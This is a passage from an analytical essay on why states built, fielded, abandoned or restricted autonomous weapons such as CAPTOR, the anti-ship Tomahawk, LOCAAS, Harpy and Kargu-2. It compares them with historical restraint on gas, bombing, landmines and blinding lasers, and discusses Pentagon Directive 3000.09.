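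The most informative case for telling a one-off prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game would be a state that could build the weapon, had a use for it, and was confident that its rival would hold back. That state would build the weapon in a prisoner's dilemma and hold back in an assurance game. Such cases are rare, and outsiders seldom know how confident a government is.

Even secret documents may not settle the matter. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The author compared the outcomes if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and he recommended building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, so we can't tell from the memorandum whether he preferred that to building alone, and the two games differ only in that preference.

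## Autonomous weapons that were built, dropped or left unused before 2022

People who ran past weapons programmes have sometimes explained why they bought a weapon, refused to fire it or let it lapse. Their accounts cover weapons that navies adopted with almost no argument, and a few that armed forces built but wouldn't use.

### Weapons that met little resistance

In 1943 both sides in the Battle of the Atlantic began using torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship. The American one, Fido, was dropped from aircraft and used underwater microphones around its middle to follow German submarines. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, calls Fido the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions. He classes such homing weapons as semi-autonomous.

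The German versions were dangerous to their own side. Scharre writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that Germany lost two U-boats that winter when their torpedoes circled back towards the noise of the boats' propellers. The German navy kept the torpedoes, evidently because it needed them badly enough to accept the risk to its own sailors. It left the homing device off for the first 400 metres, and crews began diving and going silent straight after firing.

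Ship defences became automatic because people react too slowly to incoming missiles. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun, and Aegis, a combat system that directs a ship's air and missile defences, can both attack missiles without waiting for a person. Horowitz told Schneider in an interview that an operator switches Phalanx to automatic when too many missiles are coming in. The crew decides beforehand which threats the system may shoot at, and can take back control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are near. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defences of this general kind.

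Crews don't always use a weapon's automatic mode. Frank Kendall, later the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, served with Hawk air-defence missiles during the Cold War. He told Scharre that his unit never used the automatic mode, though he could imagine an attack fast enough to require it.

The US Navy also accepted a weapon that attacked without human supervision. CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine moored in deep water that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo at a hostile one. Its published range was 8,000 yards. Work judges that the risk of a mistake was extremely low, because there were no civilians at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The navy was therefore willing to let a machine select a submarine and sink it with its crew, provided that nobody else was likely to be nearby,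 which is hard to reconcile with a general objection to machines killing people without human approval.

### The missile that officers didn't want to fire

The same navy was much warier on the surface, where merchant ships sail. From 1982 to 1994 it had the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, intended for use against Soviet ships beyond the horizon. A crew fired the missile towards a ship's estimated position, and if the ship had moved, the missile searched for it. The online directory entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes a weaving flight path on which the missile listened for radar emissions and used its own radar to lock on. Scharre considers the missile the first operational fully autonomous weapon, although nobody remarked on that at the time.

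Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on the missile, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". It flew farther than the ship's own sensors could see, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target, and the target could sail on before the missile arrived. The area to search grows with the square of the delay:

area = π × (target's speed × time since the last sighting)²

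After half an hour, a warship that can do 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is about 2,800. If the smaller area contains one merchant ship and the larger area contains four, a missile that attacks the first ship it meets has a one-in-two chance of hitting the warship after half an hour and a one-in-five chance after an hour. The real missile couldn't reliably tell warships from merchant ships. McGrath thought this risk might be acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet navy, but that a crew was unlikely to get permission to fire in anything less.

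McGrath also worried about wasting missiles. They were expensive and he had few of them, so he wanted to know that a target was there before he launched one. He thought autonomy was a poor substitute for knowing where the enemy was. When Scharre asked what feature he would most like in a future missile, McGrath chose a data link, so that the crew could send it new information in flight.

The missile's history best fits constraint, combined with a need that shrank when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Seaforces Online's *rgm-109 tomahawk ugm tlam*, a page on an enthusiasts' site, says the missiles were withdrawn in 1994 and converted into another version. Campaigners can't have caused the withdrawal. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) warned against fully autonomous weapons 18 years later, and said they did not yet exist. The navy's need has since returned, and the Pentagon's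 test office, DOT&E, lists a new Tomahawk with a seeker for use against ships as being in development.

### LOCAAS

Vehicles on land are harder to find than ships because they can hide among other things. After the 1991 Gulf War, American developers worked on the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small loitering munition meant to hunt mobile missile launchers. It weighed 45 kilograms and was less than a metre long. According to *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (Parsch, 2006), it could fly about 230 metres above the ground for half an hour, scanning with a laser and comparing what it found with stored target signatures. The Federation of American Scientists records a $32.9 million prototype contract in December 1998. In March 2003, a complete version found and destroyed a target by itself.

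The Pentagon never fielded it. Work explains that Pentagon leaders feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially as it searched a wider area or for longer. He writes that a data link would have let a person intervene, but would also have added cost and created new vulnerabilities.

Fear of unsupervised attacks can't be the whole explanation, because Lockheed Martin added a link that should have removed that fear. Parsch describes a two-way satellite connection, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a successful flight in which the munition searched for targets with an operator in the loop. The extra cost may have mattered, or the Pentagon may have lost interest while it was fighting insurgents who had few tanks or missile launchers. Work also had a reason to stress caution, since he was arguing that the Pentagon handles autonomy responsibly and used LOCAAS as his example of a promising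 weapon that it gave up because of the risk.

In Iraq in 2003, American forces used a bomb that released 40 submunitions, each of which could find an armoured vehicle with its own sensors and fire at it. The submunitions chose individual vehicles much as LOCAAS did, but each had only a few seconds to search, above a group of tanks that a person had already located. One bomb could cover up to 15 acres, while LOCAAS could search 62 square miles, about 2,600 times as much. Since the Pentagon was content to let software pick out a tank, its doubts about LOCAAS probably concerned how widely and how long the software would search.

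### Harpy

Israel's Harpy can search for much longer than LOCAAS, and its maker has exported it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Chinese engineers have reportedly copied it. The Harpy attacks air-defence radars, whose crews often switch them off to avoid giving away their position. HARM, an American radar-seeking missile, is in the air for only about four and a half minutes, so the pilot needs to know of a particular radar before firing. The Harpy can circle for hours until a crew turns its radar back on.

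Radars are also unusually easy targets to recognise because they broadcast their location. Scharre contrasts them with targets such as tanks, which software has to pick out from background clutter. Kendall told Scharre that he didn't expect many people to object to an autonomous weapon that attacked enemy radars. In terms of the rule for when a state builds, the Harpy met a real need and raised few normative objections, and the technology of the 1980s was good enough.

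Few other countries built a weapon like the Harpy, and lack of need seems a better explanation than scruples. The United States began a similar weapon, Tacit Rainbow, but cancelled it during development. It already had the HARM missile, as well as aircraft and other sensors to find radars for HARM to hit. A country without such a network gains more from a weapon that searches for its own targets. The reasons for the cancellation may have been more mundane, though. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, still described the Harpy as one of the few systems that could loiter and search for its own targets. Its successor, the Harop, has a link that lets a person choose the target.

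### The SGR-A1 and the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

South Korea bought the Harpy, which attacks radars without human approval, but it has been much less open about a machine that might shoot people. The SGR-A1 is a fixed robot gun that Samsung developed for the border with North Korea. In 2007, *IEEE Spectrum* reported that it had a fully autonomous mode. A Samsung engineer told the magazine that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, which left open whether a human had to. After alarmed press coverage, a company spokesman said in 2010 that the robot could not fire automatically. Scharre concludes that outsiders can't know whether this is true without inspecting the gun.

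South Korea held back only if the spokesman was right. In that case, its restraint might be good evidence of a preference, since few countries face a more immediate threat. But South Korea may have doubted that a camera could tell an infiltrator from a defector or one of its own soldiers. It also had plenty of guards who could press the button, so an automatic mode might have added little.

Bad publicity also changed how Lockheed Martin described the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can fly up to 500 nautical miles. After the US Navy retired the anti-ship Tomahawk, it had to rely on the Harpoon, which reaches only 67. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) described a 2013 test of the new missile off southern California. A B-1 bomber launched the missile, which broke contact with its operators halfway, selected one of three ships and struck an unmanned freighter. Before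 the article, Lockheed Martin's website used the word "autonomous" three times. Afterwards the company changed the word to "semiautonomous" in several places, and eventually removed both words. Scharre presumes that the missile stayed the same.

He judges the missile semi-autonomous based on a company video. In the video, a satellite locates a group of enemy ships and a sailor fires at a particular cruiser. Once out of contact, the missile detects five objects, narrows them down to three, and picks the one that matches the cruiser. Markoff's description of the test also fits this reading. An observer who saw a missile select one ship out of three couldn't tell whether it was choosing its own target or finding the one a person had assigned.

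The navy again needed a long-range anti-ship missile, and it met that need without returning to the old Tomahawk's open-ended search. In the video, the new missile receives a specific target before launch, stays linked to its operators for as long as it can, and distinguishes between ships when it arrives. This is close to what McGrath wanted. 19FortyFive reports that a navy jet fired one in July 2024 to help sink a retired warship in an exercise.

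### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts seemed to report that autonomous weapons had hunted soldiers in Libya. During 2020, forces loyal to the country's UN-recognised government had used Turkish equipment to drive the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli. In a passage that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition.

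Several news outlets went further than the panel and suggested that robots might have killed people on their own for the first time. The panel grouped the Kargu-2 with other drones and described how the weapons had been programmed, but it did not identify an attack in which nobody had chosen the target. James Vincent made much the same point in an article for *The Verge*, which Rešlová also reprints. But even he wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" in these attacks, a phrase the panel had used about air-defence systems.

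The manufacturer, STM, denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, insisted in the EurAsian Times that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes the Turkish official Ismail Demir, who said that the armed forces' procedure for giving the final order ruled out an autonomous attack. But a procedure doesn't show what a particular operator did, and STM itself had advertised that the drone used machine learning against vehicles and people. More recently, in an STM press release, Güleryüz called a Kargu that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous". A video that STM (2025) presented at an arms fair shows six Kargus automatically dividing targets among themselves, in this case a mock vehicle and a group of mock soldiers. Because STM has denied autonomy to reporters but promoted it to customers, its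 statements are weak evidence either way.

Autonomy is mostly a matter of software, so it is as hard to prove after an attack as it is to inspect beforehand. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, told Vincent that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Finding the relevant software in the wreckage would show that the drone could operate autonomously, but not necessarily which mode the operator had selected.

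Proof that the radio link was dead wouldn't be enough either, because terminal guidance also works without one. An investigator would need to find out how the target was chosen, which probably means recovering records from the drone or its operator. But the drone has usually blown up, and the operator belongs to the side under suspicion. The war-studies lecturer Jack McDonald pointed out that in Libya it was hard even to attribute casualties to a particular weapon, because the same battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles.

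Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, wants investigators to adapt methods from drone forensics to check such cases afterwards. The same difficulty arises in Ukraine, where Heller (2023) found it unclear whether anyone had used two drones, the Lancet and the Punisher, fully autonomously. Armed forces may therefore have used autonomous weapons more often than the public record suggests, and the most famous reported case, in Libya, may never have happened.

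### What separates the weapons that spread

| Weapon | Need | Reliability | Cost | Objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedoes | High in wartime | German ones sometimes turned back | No known obstacle | Little | Widely used |
| Phalanx and Aegis | High, since people are too slow | Adequate with a crew watching | No known obstacle | Little | In service |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Fell after the Cold War | Confused warships and merchant ships | High for each shot | None organised | Withdrawn, never fired in combat |
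| LOCAAS | Unclear by the 2000s | Worked in tests, doubted over wide areas | Low, but a link added to it | Fear of mistakes | Never fielded |
| Harpy | High for states that can't easily locate radars | Good, since radars emit a signal | No known obstacle | Little | Exported to five countries |
| SGR-A1 | High | Unknown | Unknown | Alarm in the press | Fielded, autonomy disputed |
| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | High again | Can tell ships apart | Unknown | Alarm in the press | Fielded, with a person choosing the target |
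| Kargu-2 | High in Libya | Unknown | Unknown | Alarm after the UN report | Exported, autonomous use unproven |

The weapons' reliability and the need for them explain these outcomes better than public objections do. Public alarm changed what companies said about three of the weapons, but it did not clearly stop any among these cases. Reliability also depends on where a weapon is used. CAPTOR only had to recognise the sound of a submarine in deep, otherwise empty water, while the anti-ship Tomahawk had to tell its target from passing freighters.

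Still, unreliability holds a government back more if it cares who gets hit. Part of the normative cost can be written as

chance of hitting the wrong target × how much the government minds

If a government gives its moral objection to an error a weight of 30 and the weapon errs 20 per cent of the time, the expected objection is 6. If better software cuts the error rate to 5 per cent, it falls to 1.5. For a government with no such objection, the figure is zero in both cases, although it may still regret the wasted missile. Scruples about errors may therefore well have helped to keep LOCAAS out of service, even if nobody objected to autonomy as such, and these scruples weaken as the software improves.

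### Programmes that never got that far

Some of the most important decisions may have concerned the aircraft rather than the targeting software. Scharre points out that a drone can fly home if it finds nothing, which would remove McGrath's worry about wasting an expensive missile on an empty sea. The Pentagon was developing suitable aircraft, and in 2004 its experimental X-45A became the first drone designed for combat missions to fly in a demonstration. But the Pentagon scrapped the programme behind it in 2006, at the height of a boom in defence spending. The navy carried on alone, then scaled back its plans to a surveillance drone in 2011 and 2012, and later settled on a tanker, even though Congress was pressing for a combat drone and Chinese missiles could outrange the navy's carrier jets. Scharre blames a military culture resistant to giving combat jobs to uncrewed aircraft. This organisational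 constraint would have applied even to a drone that attacked only targets approved by a person.

Official explanations like Work's are also selective, and these cases come mostly from the United States and its allies, whose officers and companies talk fairly openly. Secret programmes are missing, as are ideas that nobody put forward. Under the Pentagon's original 2012 directive, a new kind of autonomous weapon needed approval from three senior officials. Kendall, who was one of them, told Scharre that no weapon had ever come close to triggering that review. Engineers may have expected a refusal, or commanders may have had no use for such a weapon, but if nobody wrote a proposal, there is no record of the reason.

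## Why states held back from other weapons

Other weapons conflicted with the habits of armed forces before combat drones did. In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro studied three ways of fighting that governments condemned as barbarous between the world wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War wanting limits on all three. By October 1939, German submarines were attacking British merchant ships mostly without restriction, and the limits on bombing broke down during 1940. Neither country used gas against the other.

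### Submarines, bombers and gas

Treaties are a poor guide to which limits lasted. In 1936 both countries reaffirmed a rule that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. They had no treaty on bombing, only pledges made at the start of the war, but those pledges lasted months longer than the submarine rule. The 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on the first use of gas did hold.

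The balance of forces does not explain restraint any better. On 7 May 1940 Winston Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Britain was weaker in the air. Eight days later, with Churchill now prime minister, Britain approved a bombing offensive against Germany.

Legro's own explanation is organisational culture, meaning an armed force's beliefs about the right way to fight. This is close to doctrine but also includes unwritten habits. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) tests the idea on accidents, because an accident gives a government an excuse to escalate if it wants one.

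On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner Athenia, and 112 people died. Its captain had orders to spare such ships, and the evening was clear. But German crews had trained to attack trade, with little practice in telling one kind of ship from another. The Royal Navy had little regard for attacks on trade, and that December a British submarine let the German liner Bremen go when it was within easy range.

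Britain escalated the war in the air. When British bombers struck Mönchengladbach in May 1940, possibly by accident, the German air force did not retaliate, because it saw its main job as supporting the army. In August, twelve German bombers overshot their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set off for Berlin. The Royal Air Force had believed since the First World War that bombing the enemy's homeland was the way to win.

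Accidents with gas did not lead to gas warfare, even when they killed many people. When Polish troops used mustard gas against German soldiers in 1939, German commanders assumed that nobody senior had ordered it, and a general stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas, and the Allies tried to cover up the incident. Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and German officers thought it would slow down an army that relied on speed.

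Legro tests four theories against seven cases. The theory based on culture fits all seven. The usual theory of military organisations, which predicts that they will escalate with any weapon they have trained to use, fits three. The security dilemma and Clausewitz's idea of "friction" (the confusion of war) fit two each. Legro knew the outcomes when he worked out what each theory predicted, so culture's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

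Comparing two countries does strengthen the evidence, though. If each of the three weapons either has a feature or lacks it, there are eight possible patterns, and two of them separate gas from submarines and bombing. An irrelevant feature therefore has a one-in-four chance of seeming to explain why only the gas limits held. But Germany was first to break the limits on submarines, Britain was first to break those on bombing, and neither broke those on gas. With two countries and three weapons there are 64 possible patterns, and only two fit, so the chance falls to one in 32. The real chance is higher, since each country was reacting to the other. Anything that was the same for both countries, such as the text of a treaty or the horror of a weapon, can't explain why they broke different limits.

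Culture, in Legro's sense, is hard to separate from usefulness, because officers disliked gas partly for practical reasons. But in a 1939 review the British expected gas to matter more than it had in the First World War, and after tests that winter they judged it a weapon of great value. The Royal Air Force, meanwhile, kept believing in a bombing campaign that wasn't working as intended. In the rule for when a state builds a weapon, culture seems to have changed the value officers saw in the weapon, with little effect on the normative cost. Legro's *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* treats wartime decisions as a hard test of this argument, since the pressures of war should override a service's habits.

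### The chemical and nuclear taboos

Moral objections still seem to have mattered in some places. The Allies burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, but Legro points out that some people considered gas illegitimate for the same task. In their 1996 essay *Norms and Deterrence*, Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation can't explain such cases. By the last year of the war, Japan could hardly have retaliated with gas, and American troops were suffering heavy losses on islands where gas might have helped. They conclude that part of the reason the United States didn't use gas was a taboo, a shared belief that decent states don't use such weapons.

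They make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. The United States had the only ones until 1949, and later fought in Korea and Vietnam without using them, against enemies that had none. Tannenwald's later book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, draws on records of officials' private discussions. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the taboo and wanted to get rid of it. Their complaints are better evidence than a speech praising restraint, because people don't usually complain about a rule that doesn't constrain them.

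Price traces the gas taboo partly to luck. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread gas, before anyone had a useful one. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead, and argued that cylinders weren't shells. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the war. But the declaration had already marked gas as a special kind of weapon, and campaigners could build on that afterwards. A ban that fails completely in one war can therefore still help to produce restraint in the next.

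A taboo doesn't explain the most famous case of restraint well. In 1945 Nazi Germany faced destruction and had large stocks of gas, but it didn't use them on the battlefield. Fear of Allied retaliation against German cities and the army's dislike of gas are more plausible reasons than moral scruples, since the same government murdered people with gas in death camps.

A rival view is that states mostly give up weapons they have little use for. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and the gas then hinders both armies. Governments have used gas mainly against people without protection or the means to retaliate: Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Iraq against Iranian troops and Kurdish villagers, and Syria against its own towns. This pattern is more consistent with usefulness and fear of retaliation than with a universal taboo.

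Nuclear weapons are harder to explain on this view. They are powerful, and the states that have them have kept them. The taboo covers their use but not their possession, and it doesn't depend on a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. However, there were few good targets for one in Korea or Vietnam, and American leaders also worried about what the Soviet Union would do.

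### Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Three more recent bans can be used to compare the two views. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy, in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, call this an important example of a successful pre-emptive ban, though some states, apparently including the United States, were already developing the weapons.

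This case offers some support for both views. The Red Cross and others had campaigned against blinding lasers as cruel, and doctors could do little for a burned retina. But armies gave up very little by accepting the ban. It doesn't cover lasers that dazzle people temporarily, or those that measure distances and guide bombs, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. The development programmes suggest that the weapon had some military value, so the objections probably did make the difference, but that value was small.

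Anti-personnel landmines are a better test because armies had used them for generations. More than 160 states have joined the 1997 treaty banning them, and more than 110 have joined the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Reeves and colleagues expect the United States to keep rejecting legal limits that could weaken it in war. So far the evidence fits the usefulness view, because most of the states that gave up mines had no land war to prepare for, and the biggest military powers kept theirs.

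Some states left weapons treaties when their need for the weapons rose. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. Finland had joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. A state at war remains bound by the treaty until the fighting ends, so Ukraine couldn't leave and instead announced that it was suspending its obligations.

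Five of the treaty's more than 160 members have withdrawn, all of them among the seven members that border Russia without being its ally. Of the other two, Ukraine suspended the treaty and Norway stayed in. The ban lasted among states with no use for the weapon and failed almost everywhere the need returned, so it was mostly holding back states that weren't tempted.

Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the mine ban treaty, and its government said it regretted Finland's decision to leave. Perhaps Norway objects to mines more strongly, or perhaps its short Arctic border is easier to defend without them. For the states that left, other things had changed besides their need for mines. Russia, which had never joined the treaty, was laying mines all over Ukraine, and leaving in a group was less embarrassing than leaving alone.

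These countries took back mines, but none proposed to leave the treaty banning chemical weapons, even though the enemy and the danger of invasion were the same in both cases. A taboo would explain the difference, since gas carries a much stronger stigma than mines. Usefulness would also explain it, since a minefield slows an invading army and gas would do little against troops with masks.

### Two treaties that already deal with autonomy

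The landmine treaty contains a rule about human control. It bans mines that a victim sets off by stepping on them or touching a wire, and allows those that a soldier sets off by hand. The American Claymore mine can work either way, so whether it is legal depends on how its crew has rigged it. The drafters accepted this, even though an inspector looking at a Claymore in a warehouse can't tell how anyone will use it.

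The cluster munitions convention, by contrast, allows some weapons that choose their own targets. It exempts weapons that release fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy enough, can detect and attack a single target, and has devices to make it harmless if it fails. European armies that gave up cluster bombs could therefore keep artillery shells whose submunitions find an armoured vehicle by themselves. The bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003 releases too many submunitions to qualify. The negotiators worried mainly about small bombs that hit civilians or lay unexploded in fields for years, and they accepted weapons that chose their own targets because these made such harm less likely.

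Governments have therefore banned some weapons that attack without a further human decision and favoured others, depending on who was likely to get hurt. The histories of LOCAAS and CAPTOR fit this pattern, because the danger to bystanders seemed to matter more than autonomy itself.

### Which weapons accept regulation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed attempts to control weapons ranging from poison in ancient times and the crossbow in the Middle Ages to submarines, gas, nuclear missiles and cluster munitions. They examined what states did as well as what they signed, because some restraint has lasted without a treaty and some treaties have failed to restrain states.

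They explain success by two factors. Control is desirable if a weapon seems horrible or disruptive enough to outweigh its military value. Control is feasible if the limit is clear, if states can comply and check on each other, and if only a few states need to agree. Control can meet one of these conditions but not the other. Most governments in 1939 would have liked to protect cities from bombing, for instance. But their bombers missed by miles, so they could not keep to a limit that allowed attacks on factories but not on the houses next to them, whereas a ban on any use of gas was much easier to obey.

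Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that states might agree to limit particular uses. To check compliance, they suggest intrusive inspections, or limits on things outsiders can see, such as a weapon's physical features, its behaviour, or the computing hardware behind it. This seems sensible, but their two factors are broad enough to fit almost any outcome, since one can always explain a failed ban by saying that the weapon was too valuable.

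The legal scholar Sean Watts gives a more specific list. He starts from three old principles of the law of war: weapons should not cause unnecessary suffering, should not hit civilians and soldiers alike, and should not be dishonourable. He then adds six traits, which Reeves and colleagues apply to autonomous weapons:

| Trait | What past cases suggest | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States seldom give up weapons that work well | Counts against regulation |
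| Novelty | States regulate unfamiliar weapons more readily, though submarines and nuclear weapons resisted | Unclear |
| Deployment | Regulation is easier before armies depend on a weapon | Mixed, since some types are already in service |
| Medical compatibility | Wounds that army doctors can't treat encourage regulation | Counts against, since the wounds are ordinary |
| Disruptiveness | Strong states restrict weapons that threaten their position | May favour limits on sales |
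| Notoriety | Public alarm encourages regulation | Counts in favour |

Landmines would have scored badly on this list because they were useful, familiar and in service almost everywhere. Public alarm still produced a treaty, but it didn't bind the states with the largest armies, and some members left when mines became useful to them again. A weapon's notoriety may be enough to get a treaty signed, but states decide whether to join and stay based on how effective the weapon is.

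### Where autonomous weapons fit

Weapons that search wide areas have most in common with the submarine of 1939. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship exposed itself to attack, and a drone that needs a person's approval has to keep a radio link that the enemy can jam. In both cases the humane rule makes the weapon less useful, so a state that is losing has a strong reason to abandon the rule. The rule against gas didn't have this problem, because an army could fight its usual way without gas.

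Autonomous weapons also lack some of the features that made blinding lasers easy to ban. They kill with ordinary explosives, so photographs of the injuries would look like those from any other war. Many countries can build them, whereas the main nuclear treaties needed only two signatures. And a limit on autonomy would have to allow the ship defences that dozens of navies already use, so it would resemble the rules on bombing more than a simple rule like "no gas".

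In a few ways, autonomous weapons resemble the weapons that states have successfully restricted. Few armies depend on autonomous weapons that target people, so governments could still act before these become routine, as they did with blinding lasers. A ban on only these weapons would be clearer than a ban on autonomy in general, and it would leave armies free to use autonomous weapons against radars, ships and tanks. It would probably hold best if officers doubted that the weapons were useful.

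Legro's findings suggest paying attention to which weapons the armed forces themselves favor. Pilots who dislike combat drones may restrain their country more reliably than a treaty does, as long as they run the air force. A new branch whose budget and promotions depend on drones would make restraint less likely, much as Germany's submarine service did. The new branch's officers would also be the ones advising the government after an accident.

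### How far the analogies go

There are only a few cases to study, and historians write about gas, nuclear weapons and landmines because each caused a public quarrel. Ideas that nobody put forward are missing from this record, as they are from the record of autonomous weapons. The bans also influenced one another. Campaigners against cluster munitions copied the landmine campaign, so the two are not independent evidence that such campaigns work.

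Reeves and colleagues add that Watts drew mostly on attempts to ban a single weapon completely. The term "autonomous weapons" covers missile defences, aircraft and drones, and governments are more likely to regulate these than to ban them all. The history of napalm or blinding lasers is less useful for understanding a rule that would allow a weapon in one setting and forbid it in another.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is especially weak for software. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, and experts on both sides could check the readings against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI, and methods for working out what happens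 inside a neural network are too immature for experts to accept as proof.

Converting an SS-25 missile into an SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, would have required a factory, and satellites might have seen the work. Installing new targeting software leaves nothing for satellites to see. A crew can also re-rig a Claymore mine undetected, so that it fires by tripwire, which the landmine treaty bans. That treaty has still lasted a quarter of a century, but mostly among states that had no reason to cheat.

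## What governments say they will and will not build

Outsiders can rarely inspect a government's targeting software, so they study what the government says about it. Nearly every government gains something by sounding responsible, so one that plans to build a weapon may make the same promise as one that finds it repugnant.

A government's promise to hold back from building a weapon is better evidence of sincerity when fewer insincere governments would make it. Suppose we think a government is 50 per cent likely to be sincere. Sincere governments always make a certain declaration, and insincere ones make it 90 per cent of the time because it doesn't constrain them. After hearing it, we should put the chance of sincerity at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 53 per cent. If the government instead signs a treaty with inspections, which all sincere governments but only a tenth of insincere ones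 would sign, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. But a government with no use for the weapon would sign as readily as one with scruples, so signing can make a hidden plan unlikely without showing why the government is holding back.

Admissions deserve more weight than promises. A few official statements about autonomous weapons are as revealing as Eisenhower's private complaints about the nuclear taboo.

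### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. People often mistake it for a ban on killer robots. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. He added that it doesn't cover early scientific research either. We can believe him, because an official who wanted to make his country look restrained would hardly have volunteered this.

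The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the Arms Control Association points out has lacked a clear definition. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise judgment hours before an attack, by deciding that a valley contains enemy tanks and no civilians and sending in a munition to find and attack the tanks. The appropriate level of judgment could be higher over a town than over open sea.

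Most of the directive is about procedure. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. They check that it will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. They also want a legal review and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Under the rule for when a state builds, these requirements add to a weapon's cost but leave it feasible.

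We know little about how the procedure works in practice. Kendall had observed that nothing had triggered the full review, and Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that this was still true shortly before the 2023 revision. Later in 2023, DefenseScoop (2023) found that the department was not disclosing whether it had reviewed anything since.

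Officials gave different reasons for the revision. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), cited advances in technology and changes in the security environment. Horowitz said that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" drove the release. His explanation is probably closer to the truth, since the core of the policy didn't change. The new text did create a working group on autonomous weapons, described in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* (Emmons, 2023).

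In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) read the revision as an attempt to make these weapons easier to field. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers. Both could be right, because developers can learn from a clear review process how to get a weapon approved.

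### The orders of 2026

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy to make the armed forces an "AI-first" fighting force. He also told the department to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI. No American law bans autonomous weapons, so this wording allows the AI to be used in them. The Arms Control Association read the order as a sign that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

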